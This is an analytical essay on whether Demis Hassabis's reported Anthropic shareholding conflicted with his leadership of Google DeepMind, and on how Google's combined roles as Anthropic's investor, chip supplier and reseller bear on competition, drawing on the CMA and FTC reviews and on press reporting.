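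Being chief executive and chair of Google DeepMind does not by itself make someone a director of a British company. A court can treat someone who acts as a director as if they were one, but nobody seems to have suggested this about Hassabis. If a British Google company employs him, he still has a duty to serve it faithfully, and courts sometimes hold senior employees to a higher standard of loyalty. If he is an employee but not a director, his contract and any permission from Google would matter more than the Companies Act.

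### What the usual remedies would have solved

Disclosure to Google would have let Pichai take the stake into account when Hassabis gave advice about Anthropic. Public disclosure would have let shareholders and officials do the same, but neither form of disclosure would have changed Hassabis's financial incentive.

Many organizations require people to disclose their financial interests only to the organization itself. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body chaired by Hassabis's longtime associate Matt Clifford, publishes its leaders' outside jobs and directorships in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026). They must also report their personal shareholdings to the agency, but it does not publish those. If a public body can keep such holdings private, it is less surprising that Google would too.

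Approval would mean that someone who does not own the shares decided whether Hassabis could keep them. Google could have set conditions, such as buying no more shares or reporting any contact with Anthropic about its business. But Google also profits when Anthropic does well, so its managers might have been less worried about this stake than about one in OpenAI.

Recusal, or staying out of decisions that affect a private interest, would have worked well for Google's investments in Anthropic and for Anthropic's chip contracts, because Google could have handled both without Hassabis. But Gemini was most of his job, so he could hardly have recused himself from it. His change of role in August had part of the effect of recusal, although he still advises on Gemini.

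In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what the trust owns. Politicians often use them for shares that are easy to trade. Hassabis would have known that his trust contained Anthropic shares, and the trustee might have had trouble selling them while the company was private. The trust would have helped only once the trustee had sold the shares, or at least could have sold them without his knowing.

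Selling the shares or giving them to charity would have removed the incentive completely. The cleanest solution would have been to sell in the spring of 2023, when Hassabis took over Google's competing models. At the Series C price that spring, the hypothetical $500,000 investment was worth about $2.2 million, a small fraction of its value at the listing. Nobody could have known that in 2023, but the difference shows how much an executive stood to gain by keeping the shares instead of selling them.

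A sale might have needed Anthropic's consent while the company was private, because private companies often restrict who can buy their shares. Consent is no longer an obstacle now that the stock trades publicly, although early investors usually must wait some months after a listing to sell.

### If the stake was small, approved or sold

Hassabis may have invested very little. If he put $50,000 into the Series A, an extra $1 billion of yearly Anthropic sales would raise the value of his stake by only about $240,000, which is unlikely to influence someone already wealthy. But the whole stake would have been worth about $16 million at the listing, which could matter to him, depending on how much else he owned.

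Google may also have approved the stake. That would clear Hassabis of hiding it from his employer and shift the criticism to Google for letting the head of Gemini keep the shares. Google's later conduct gives this possibility some support. Pichai must have known about the stake by May 19, when the newspaper reported it. Eleven weeks later, he gave Hassabis a senior post at Alphabet and wrote that he couldn't "imagine a better person than Demis" for the work. He would have been less likely to do so if he thought Hassabis had seriously broken the rules.

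The new job also reduced the overlap with Anthropic, so it could look like an unannounced remedy for a conflict of interest. But Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" such a role, which suggests that the idea predated the newspaper report.

Hassabis may have sold his shares. If he sold them before April 2023, he never held them while running Gemini, and most of the conflict-of-interest charge fails. If he sold later, the conflict lasted until the sale. A sale after the Financial Times report would have removed the incentive from then on, but he would still have run Gemini for about three years while owning part of a rival.

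## The case that Google's several roles harm competition

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, has agreed to lend it more money, rents it chips and sells Anthropic's models for a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) points out that Amazon has all the same roles. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened a US inquiry into such partnerships as FTC chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

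A conflict like the one Hassabis's stake may create mainly threatens his employer. Harm to competition would fall on customers who pay more or get worse models, and on AI developers who can't get chips. The 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the FTC list three ways a partial stake in a rival can harm competition: the owner may compete less hard, influence the rival, or learn the rival's secrets. Most of Google's potential influence and information comes from its supply and sales contracts, not from its shares.

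### A weaker reason to compete

When a Gemini customer leaves for Claude, Google recovers part of the loss through its stake in Anthropic. This makes it a little more attractive for Google to raise prices or spend less on research, even if it loses a few more customers as a result.

Suppose Gemini has 100 customers who each pay $100 a year and bring Google $36 of profit. If Google raises the price by $5, it gains $5 from each customer who stays and loses $36 on each who leaves, so the increase raises Google's profit only if fewer than about 12 leave. Suppose also that a third of those who leave switch to Claude, roughly in line with Claude's share of the business market. On the assumptions used earlier for the $100 sale, Google recovers about 44 percent of its loss on each of them through computing rent and gains on its Anthropic shares, which raises the limit to about 14. If they buy Claude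 through Google Cloud, Google also collects a sales fee and recovers almost all of its loss on them, so the limit rises to about 17.

None of this requires Google to have a vote at Anthropic, so the usual reply that its shares are nonvoting does not address the concern. The 15 percent cap on its stake is a better reply, because it limits how much Google can recover when customers leave Gemini for Anthropic. Competition from OpenAI and others also weakens the case. In the example, two-thirds of the customers who leave Gemini go to companies other than Anthropic, and Google recovers nothing from them.

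The fee Google takes on sales of Claude may weaken competition more than its shares in Anthropic do. In 2025 Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar customers spent on Claude through their platforms, according to a Reuters calculation cited by 龙 (2026) in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The rate seems to have risen sharply since. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, writes that Anthropic's fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales came to about $7.8 billion in that half, so the cloud companies kept roughly 35 cents or more of each dollar.

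If Google's own fee is that high, Google earns more when a Google Cloud customer picks Claude than when the same customer picks Gemini, even before counting any rise in the value of its Anthropic shares. Raising the fee from the $20 assumed earlier to $35 turns Google's $10 loss for the year on the $100 sale into a $5 gain. But the published figures cover the cloud companies together, and Google may charge less than Amazon. The increase could also have happened without the cloud companies negotiating better terms, because a fee set as a share of gross profit, like the one Amazon reportedly receives, rises automatically as Anthropic's margins improve.

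### Leverage through supply and sales

Anthropic needs computing power to train and run Claude, and Google controls a large part of Anthropic's supply. Google could deliver chips late, keep the newest ones for Gemini or offer poor terms when a contract comes up for renewal. It might not even have to threaten to do so, because Anthropic might avoid strategies that it expected to cause conflict with Google. The CMA's guidance allows it to consider whether a company would avoid strategies for fear of conflict with an investor.

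The minimum commitment makes it harder for Anthropic to leave Google. If Anthropic moves work to another supplier and falls below the minimum, it pays twice for that work. A rival chip supplier would therefore have to beat capacity that Anthropic must pay for anyway. Engineers would also have to adapt Anthropic's software to the rival's chips. In their 2025 report, FTC staff identified both contractual and technical switching costs as a concern in such partnerships.

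Google also handles billing for some of Anthropic's customers. The cloud companies charge the customer, keep their fee and pass on the rest, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026). At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it. A dispute with either company could delay money that Anthropic had already earned.

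Anthropic has some protection because it buys from several competing suppliers. Customers who dislike Google's terms can buy Claude from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic itself.

Google's shares in Anthropic also discourage it from harming the company. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's stock from the listing price would cost Google about $14.7 billion, more than Google Cloud's operating income in the third quarter of 2026. The two worries therefore partly offset each other, because a larger stake gives Google less reason to compete hard with Claude but also less reason to deny Anthropic the chips it needs.

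Other AI developers don't have that protection. FTC staff raised the possibility that a cloud company would limit the computing power available to developers other than its partner. A start-up in which Google has no shares could find most of the TPUs already in use for Gemini and Claude. Google would lose some rent by turning the start-up away, but it would protect its own models and its investment in Anthropic.

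In 1957, the US Supreme Court ruled on a similar combination of roles at the chemical company du Pont, which owned 23 percent of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The court found that the shareholding broke competition law because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. Google's position differs because its Anthropic shares carry no votes and Anthropic competes with Google. But Nvidia or Amazon could make a similar complaint if Anthropic chose Google's TPU chips because of Google's investment.

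### What Google can learn about a rival

Google may be able to infer the size and timing of Anthropic's next models from its orders for computing capacity. If the Gemini sales team could see Google Cloud's bills for Claude, it would know which customers to approach and what price to beat.

FTC staff found that such partnerships can also give cloud companies information about models, development methods and chip designs, and warned that the companies might use it to build competing products. The findings are anonymized, so they don't show how much of this information Google received from Anthropic.

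The CMA had better evidence on this point because it read the two companies' internal documents. It found "significant levels of contact" but said the contact was mostly technical and concerned carrying out the computing and sales agreements. That counts against Google having directed Anthropic's business. It is less reassuring about information sharing, because technical details could be what a rival laboratory would want. The CMA did not report that anyone had passed such details to Google DeepMind.

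Google's lack of votes and the cap on its stake do little to address this concern, because Google gets the information as a supplier and reseller. Confidentiality terms and separate teams inside Google would help more. Buying from several suppliers limits what each one learns but gives more competitors access to some of the information.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic acknowledges all of these supply and information risks in its prospectus. According to Lichtenberg, it warns that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested." It adds that they have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate" and may gain insights into its operations that help their competing products.

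龙 reports that, in an earlier, confidential draft, Anthropic said the cloud companies' knowledge of its prices could affect how they allocated computing power and how hard they promoted Claude. In the same draft, Anthropic presented the partnerships as an advantage because it thought the cloud companies' sales networks reached more customers than any one organization could easily reach alone.

These warnings are evidence of what could happen, but not that any of it has happened. US companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so they have good reason to include unlikely ones. Still, Anthropic knows the unredacted contracts and did not tell investors that those contracts removed these risks.

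### The UK review

The CMA learned of Google's side letter with Anthropic only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment. It invited comments on Google's partnership with Anthropic in July and opened a formal inquiry on October 24, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). On November 19 it decided that it had no power to review the partnership as a merger.

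To have that power, the CMA had to find that the two companies were no longer fully separate businesses. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence," the ability to significantly affect a company's commercial policy. In addition, either Anthropic needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply a large enough share of some product in the UK.

The CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to consult Anthropic's managers. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice. Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon, its main provider, and it had several ways to sell Claude and several sources of money. None of the contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for its decisions. Anthropic's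 UK sales were also below the limit, and the CMA did not need to decide on the share of supply.

Anthropic welcomed the decision and called itself an independent company, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. The decision supports that description as of 2024 but does not establish that the partnership was good for competition. The CMA would have considered that only if it had first found jurisdiction. It also tested for Google's influence over Anthropic, so it did not address whether owning the shares made Google compete less hard.

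### The FTC study

The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and collected information until September. Its staff published their report on January 17, 2025, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

Staff instead named three areas to watch: access to computing power and engineers, the cost of changing suppliers, and sensitive information. Khan went further in the FTC's press release, saying such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part and stressed AI's promise for innovation and growth. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair a few days later.

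The FTC staff report identified no violation, but that does not clear Google, because the staff had not set out to judge the deals. The staff also did not report any actual harm, and the Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the report as a "nothing-burger" with no disturbing findings.

US law could in principle apply to a stake like Google's even if it gives no control. The Clayton Act forbids buying any part of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but Google would find that exemption harder to claim than a pension fund would, because Google is also Anthropic's rival and supplier. Companies generally don't have to notify the US authorities before buying nonvoting shares, so giving up the vote may have spared Google an automatic review as well as limiting its power.

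### The Google search case

The most direct threat to Google's stake in Anthropic came from an antitrust case about internet search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make Google their default search engine. That November the Justice Department proposed remedies that would have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products could compete with search, including Anthropic.

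Anthropic opposed a forced sale of Google's stake, telling the court in February 2025 that it would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder for the company to raise money, which would help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In March the Justice Department dropped the proposal, saying that new evidence showed a risk of unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

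Mehta's September 2025 decision did not require Google to sell its Anthropic shares. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Courts generally require a clear link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before they break up a company. Mehta instead banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. The Justice Department was no longer asking for a sale of the AI stakes, so he did not have to decide whether Google's investment in Anthropic harmed competition between AI models.

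Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping a wealthy backer, but its argument was reasonable at the time because it was a private company that still needed outside money to pay for computing. The argument is less persuasive now that Anthropic has well over $100 billion in cash and can sell shares to the public.

A sudden sale could still do harm, because Google owns about 1.8 times as many shares as Anthropic sold in its public offering, and selling them all at once would probably push down the price. A court could avoid most of this harm by giving Google several years to sell. Selling the shares would give Google a stronger reason to compete, but Google would keep its supply contracts and, with them, much of its leverage and information. It would also no longer have a shareholder's reason to use restraint as a supplier.

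### What has changed since the reviews

FTC staff put Google's investment at $2.55 billion, based on press reports. Google has now paid about $33 billion, 13 times as much. The facts behind the CMA's decision have also changed, but not all in the same direction.

| What the CMA relied on in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's shares had no vote | Unchanged |
| Google had no board seat | No sign of a change |
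| Amazon was the main cloud provider | Anthropic still said so in May, but its minimum commitment to Google is larger |
| The supply agreement was not exclusive | Anthropic can still use other suppliers, but owes Google a minimum until 2033 |
| Anthropic had several ways to sell Claude | Still true, but cloud marketplaces bring in much more of its revenue |
| Anthropic had several sources of funding | More true since the listing |
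| Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million | Almost certainly much higher |

The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud marketplaces rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. It was 48 percent in the first half of 2026 but 44 percent over the first nine months, which implies about 40 percent in the third quarter. Anthropic's reliance on the cloud companies' platforms for sales may therefore have peaked, though its commitments to buy computing power from them have grown.

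The size test would no longer be much of an obstacle to a UK review. The sales threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic would exceed it if only about 0.2 percent of its current revenue came from the UK. A new rule also lets the CMA examine deals by very large companies that supply at least a third of some UK market, as Google does in search, if the other company has a link to the UK.

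The CMA would still have to find that Google has material influence over Anthropic, and the case for that rests almost entirely on Google's supply of computing power. Anthropic relies on Google for far more computing power than it did in 2024, but relies on it much less for money, and Google still has no vote. A new review could well reach the same result. But the CMA cleared the partnership only "in its current form," so Google can't rely on that decision to defend contracts it signed in 2026.

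The CMA must normally refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation within four months of completion, or of the important facts becoming known if that is later. For the shares Google bought on November 20, 2026, the deadline would be around March 20, 2027. The CMA would first have to show that the purchase helped give Google influence it had previously lacked, which would be difficult for non-voting shares.

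## How Google has dealt with Anthropic in practice

Google set up a special team to catch up with Claude in coding, where Claude had its clearest lead over Gemini in early 2026. If owning part of Anthropic made Google compete less hard, the effect should have shown there.

### The coding team

By April 2026 Google DeepMind had assembled a "strike team" to improve Gemini's coding. Google's leaders, including co-founder Sergey Brin, had concluded that Claude was better at it, according to Sherwood News' *Google DeepMind builds strike team to catch up to Anthropic models*, which summarizes a report by The Information. The team works on long tasks such as writing software from scratch. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* adds that Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, were directly involved. Brin told staff that they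 "must urgently bridge the gap" in AI agents.

Google was therefore trying to beat Claude in the same month that it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic. This supports the defenders' claim that Google can invest in Anthropic and still compete with it. It doesn't show how hard Google would have tried without the shares, and OpenAI's coding tools also gave Google a reason to compete. The Information's *Why Google Is Overhauling Its AI Coding Team* (2026) reported that Google was reorganizing the team by late June, so the first attempt may not have gone well.

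### Gemini's delays and recovery

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June, but missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, counts three missed deadlines. By August, the best model Google had released ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and one or two Chinese labs.

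Google held the model back because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas like coding, according to Cai's Reuters report, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Engineers told Nolan that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee who worked on training gave a similar account in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Axios also blames low morale, which some employees tied to an April contract with the Pentagon, but Google disputes that morale caused the delays. Cai's sources mention bureaucracy, disagreements among Gemini's project leaders and a shortage of computing capacity.

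The shortage is the only one of these causes that involves Anthropic, because Google rents chips to Anthropic that Gemini could have used. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* that Google gave up its chance of leading in AI by selling computing power to "Gemini's fiercest competitors" on long contracts.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Google neglected coding in the summer of 2025, before its first big TPU deal with Anthropic that October, and most of the capacity agreed in 2026 will arrive in 2027 or later. Supplying chips to Anthropic may have made the shortage worse in 2026, but the big contracts can't explain why Google neglected coding earlier. None of these sources reports that Google held Gemini back to protect the value of its Anthropic shares.

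Kan and colleagues also wrote on August 7 that Google's odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero." But on October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, though only selected users could try the model. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth new model in seven weeks, on November 18. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As a coding agent, it scored about as well as Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task.

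Google closed most of the coding gap with a cheaper model, which is the opposite of what critics of its stake would expect. These releases are the best evidence that Google still competes with Anthropic. But competition from OpenAI could have led to the same releases, because Google would have needed a better Gemini even if it no longer minded losing customers to Claude.

### Who gets the TPUs

Pichai and his senior executives decide how to divide Google's chips. In April 2026 he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing power each project and team uses. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, Kurian described regular meetings with Pichai to balance the needs of cloud customers, consumer products and DeepMind's research. Neither said who approved Anthropic's contracts.

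Google says its own most advanced research comes first when it allocates compute. On the July earnings call, managers ranked it ahead of Search, YouTube and Google Cloud, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) describes an October interview in which Pichai repeated this and acknowledged that the policy can limit Google Cloud's sales in the short term.

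Some of Google's researchers feel they lose out to paying customers, according to The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story. One of them, Andrew Dai, noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to build AI that understood images better, but concluded he would never get enough chips at Google and left to start a company. CNBC reported similar frustration in August, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*.

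Both accounts can be true. Google gives training Gemini priority for computing power, and many of the complaints come from people with other projects, who compete for the rest. Their complaints are weak evidence that Gemini lacked computing power. One exception is Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini and felt that Google gave too little to the later stages of its training.

The shortage also began before Anthropic's largest contracts. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that Google merged its two AI laboratories in 2023 partly because it lacked the computing power for two frontier projects. Dai said that in 2024 Google paused some other research for about three months because of one large training run.

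Anthropic has one advantage over Google's own teams, which is that Google treats its commitments to customers as binding. Pichai told Cheeky Pint that they are "sacrosanct." Google plans its capacity two to three years ahead, so if Gemini needs more chips than expected, Google can't simply take them back from Anthropic. Google's researchers have no such guarantee, and a source told CNBC that priorities can change with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

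Kan and colleagues estimate that Google will sell more than 20 percent of the TPUs it ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic. This excludes the chips Anthropic rents from Google Cloud. They write that Meta and SpaceX rent out spare capacity on terms that let the two companies reclaim it for their own research.

*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because it could not meet demand. A critic could point out that Google might have served Meta with chips it had promised to Anthropic. Google could reply that it had to honor its contracts, and that nobody knew years earlier how much Gemini Meta would want.

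No source reports that Google delivered Anthropic's chips late or kept the newest ones from it, so the fear that Google would withhold chips from a rival has no public evidence so far. The opposite complaint, that Google has been generous to Anthropic in ways that hurt Gemini, has more support.

Google would have good reasons to sell chips to Anthropic even if it had no stake in the company. Kan and colleagues expect its cloud division's revenue from outside AI customers and TPU sales to reach almost $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, with operating margins in the high 30s. They put Gemini's annual revenue at $12 billion in mid-2026, which is far smaller, though this compares a forecast with a current figure. Kurian adds that higher volumes get Google better terms from its suppliers, and that outside customers can use chips that would otherwise sit idle at night.

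Google also sells TPUs to companies in which it has no known stake. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI plans to buy them and Oracle will rent them out. Google would have little reason to supply OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, if it were selling chips mainly to raise the value of its Anthropic shares.

### Selling Claude through Google Cloud

Google Cloud sells Claude to thousands of businesses, including Shopify, Coinbase and Palo Alto Networks, according to The Next Web. The published marketplace figures combine Google with Amazon and Microsoft, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from Google's sales.

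Stratechery asked Kurian whether it still counts as a win for Google when Anthropic takes a deal from Gemini. He didn't answer directly, but said Google earns money from many parts of its technology, that this income helps pay for its research, and that "we don't see it as a zero sum." This is close to the hedging argument outside commentators make, although Kurian based his on chip and software sales and did not mention Google's shares in Anthropic.

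Kan and colleagues found that Claude and other outside models had strengthened the growth of Google's platform for business AI. Growth in the amount of text that customers process by connecting their software directly to Gemini slowed from 60 percent in the first quarter to 38 percent in the second. A simple explanation is that customers wanted the better coding model, though a critic might suspect that Google was steering them toward Claude to collect the fee. Kurian also said he would welcome OpenAI's models on the platform, so Google is willing to sell a competitor's product even when it doesn't own part of the competitor.

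### Jumper's move to Anthropic

In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Two days earlier Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, had announced that he was moving to OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two other AlphaFold scientists, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic.

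No source reports that Hassabis encouraged Jumper, his best-known colleague, to join Anthropic, though a critic could note that he stood to gain from the move, if only slightly, because he had invested in the company. Shazeer, who was also senior, left for a laboratory in which Hassabis has no reported stake.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that employees gave more ordinary reasons for the departures. They said rivals were recruiting aggressively, people were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. Nolan also describes pay packages that can turn early employees into billionaires.

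Google also tried to keep people. One engineer told Nolan about large retention bonuses, and Anna Goldie, a researcher who left to found a start-up, said Google had offered her more computing power to stay. Google told Axios that it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier. The bonuses and the offer of computing power may reflect concern about losing researchers to a company Google partly owned, though the bonuses may also have been meant to stop people from joining Meta or OpenAI.

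### Why Hassabis stepped aside

According to the best-sourced accounts, the changes that led to the August 2026 reorganization began well before the Financial Times reported Hassabis's stake. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people who said he had been handing over his daily duties for at least a year. They said that nobody forced him out, and that he had found little satisfaction in being a technology executive and was more interested in science and in preventing AI from causing a catastrophe.

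Cai presents the change more as part of Google's effort to catch up. Two of Cai's sources say that Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. Five say that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year by August. The Information also wrote that Hassabis had not been running the laboratory day to day.

If these accounts are right, Hassabis had fewer chances to favor Anthropic than his title suggested. The charge against him is strongest if, as head of Google DeepMind, he made the main decisions about Gemini. But he still held the job and could presumably have stepped in on any decision he cared about. Google also has an interest in describing his departure as gradual and friendly, and most of the sources are anonymous.

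One of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, was also the laboratory's main contact with Google Cloud. That put Hassabis at some distance from the division that sells chips to Anthropic, though Kurian said in April that he worked closely with both men on Gemini.

Google Cloud's leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu's promotion and expected it to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs, according to Reuters' *Google shakes AI leadership, DeepMind chief shifts role*. The disputes suggest that DeepMind under Hassabis was fighting to keep the chips, whereas an executive who wanted to help Anthropic would have been happy to let Google Cloud have them. Reuters also reported in 2025 that Hassabis opposed some projects that could have made money for Alphabet. His allies rejected the idea that he neglected the business, but if the report is accurate, his preference for science explains his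 opposition without any reference to Anthropic.

This evidence is indirect, because nobody has described what Hassabis said about Anthropic's contracts. He may also have stayed out of those discussions because of his shares, as a careful employer would have asked him to. Google has not said whether it arranged this.

### Hassabis and Amodei on slowing AI

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). To a critic, Hassabis's support could look like a Google executive helping a company he had invested in.

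Hassabis had expressed similar views long before. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, he signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from a conference of AI researchers. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, he said that as AI approached human abilities, it might be best to stop improving its performance for a time and study the systems in detail. In January 2023, he told Time magazine that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things.

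Hassabis usually attached a condition to his support for a pause in AI development. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. He did not propose that Google stop alone. In an interview with Fortune at the same event, he said he was proud of having restored a culture of "shipping things fast" at Google. He did not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

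His support in September fits this record, because several competing companies had backed Amodei's call. His new job may also have made it easier to speak up, since he was no longer responsible for releasing Gemini on time.

It isn't clear that a slowdown would make Anthropic's shares more valuable. It might protect Claude's lead, but it would also delay the new models that investors were counting on. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's more detailed proposal in November "regulatory capture," meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors. If Sacks is right, Google would benefit too, and Hassabis would have had a financial reason to support the idea even if he had never owned Anthropic shares. Altman's support probably doesn't come from a wish to help Anthropic, because he runs its main competitor.
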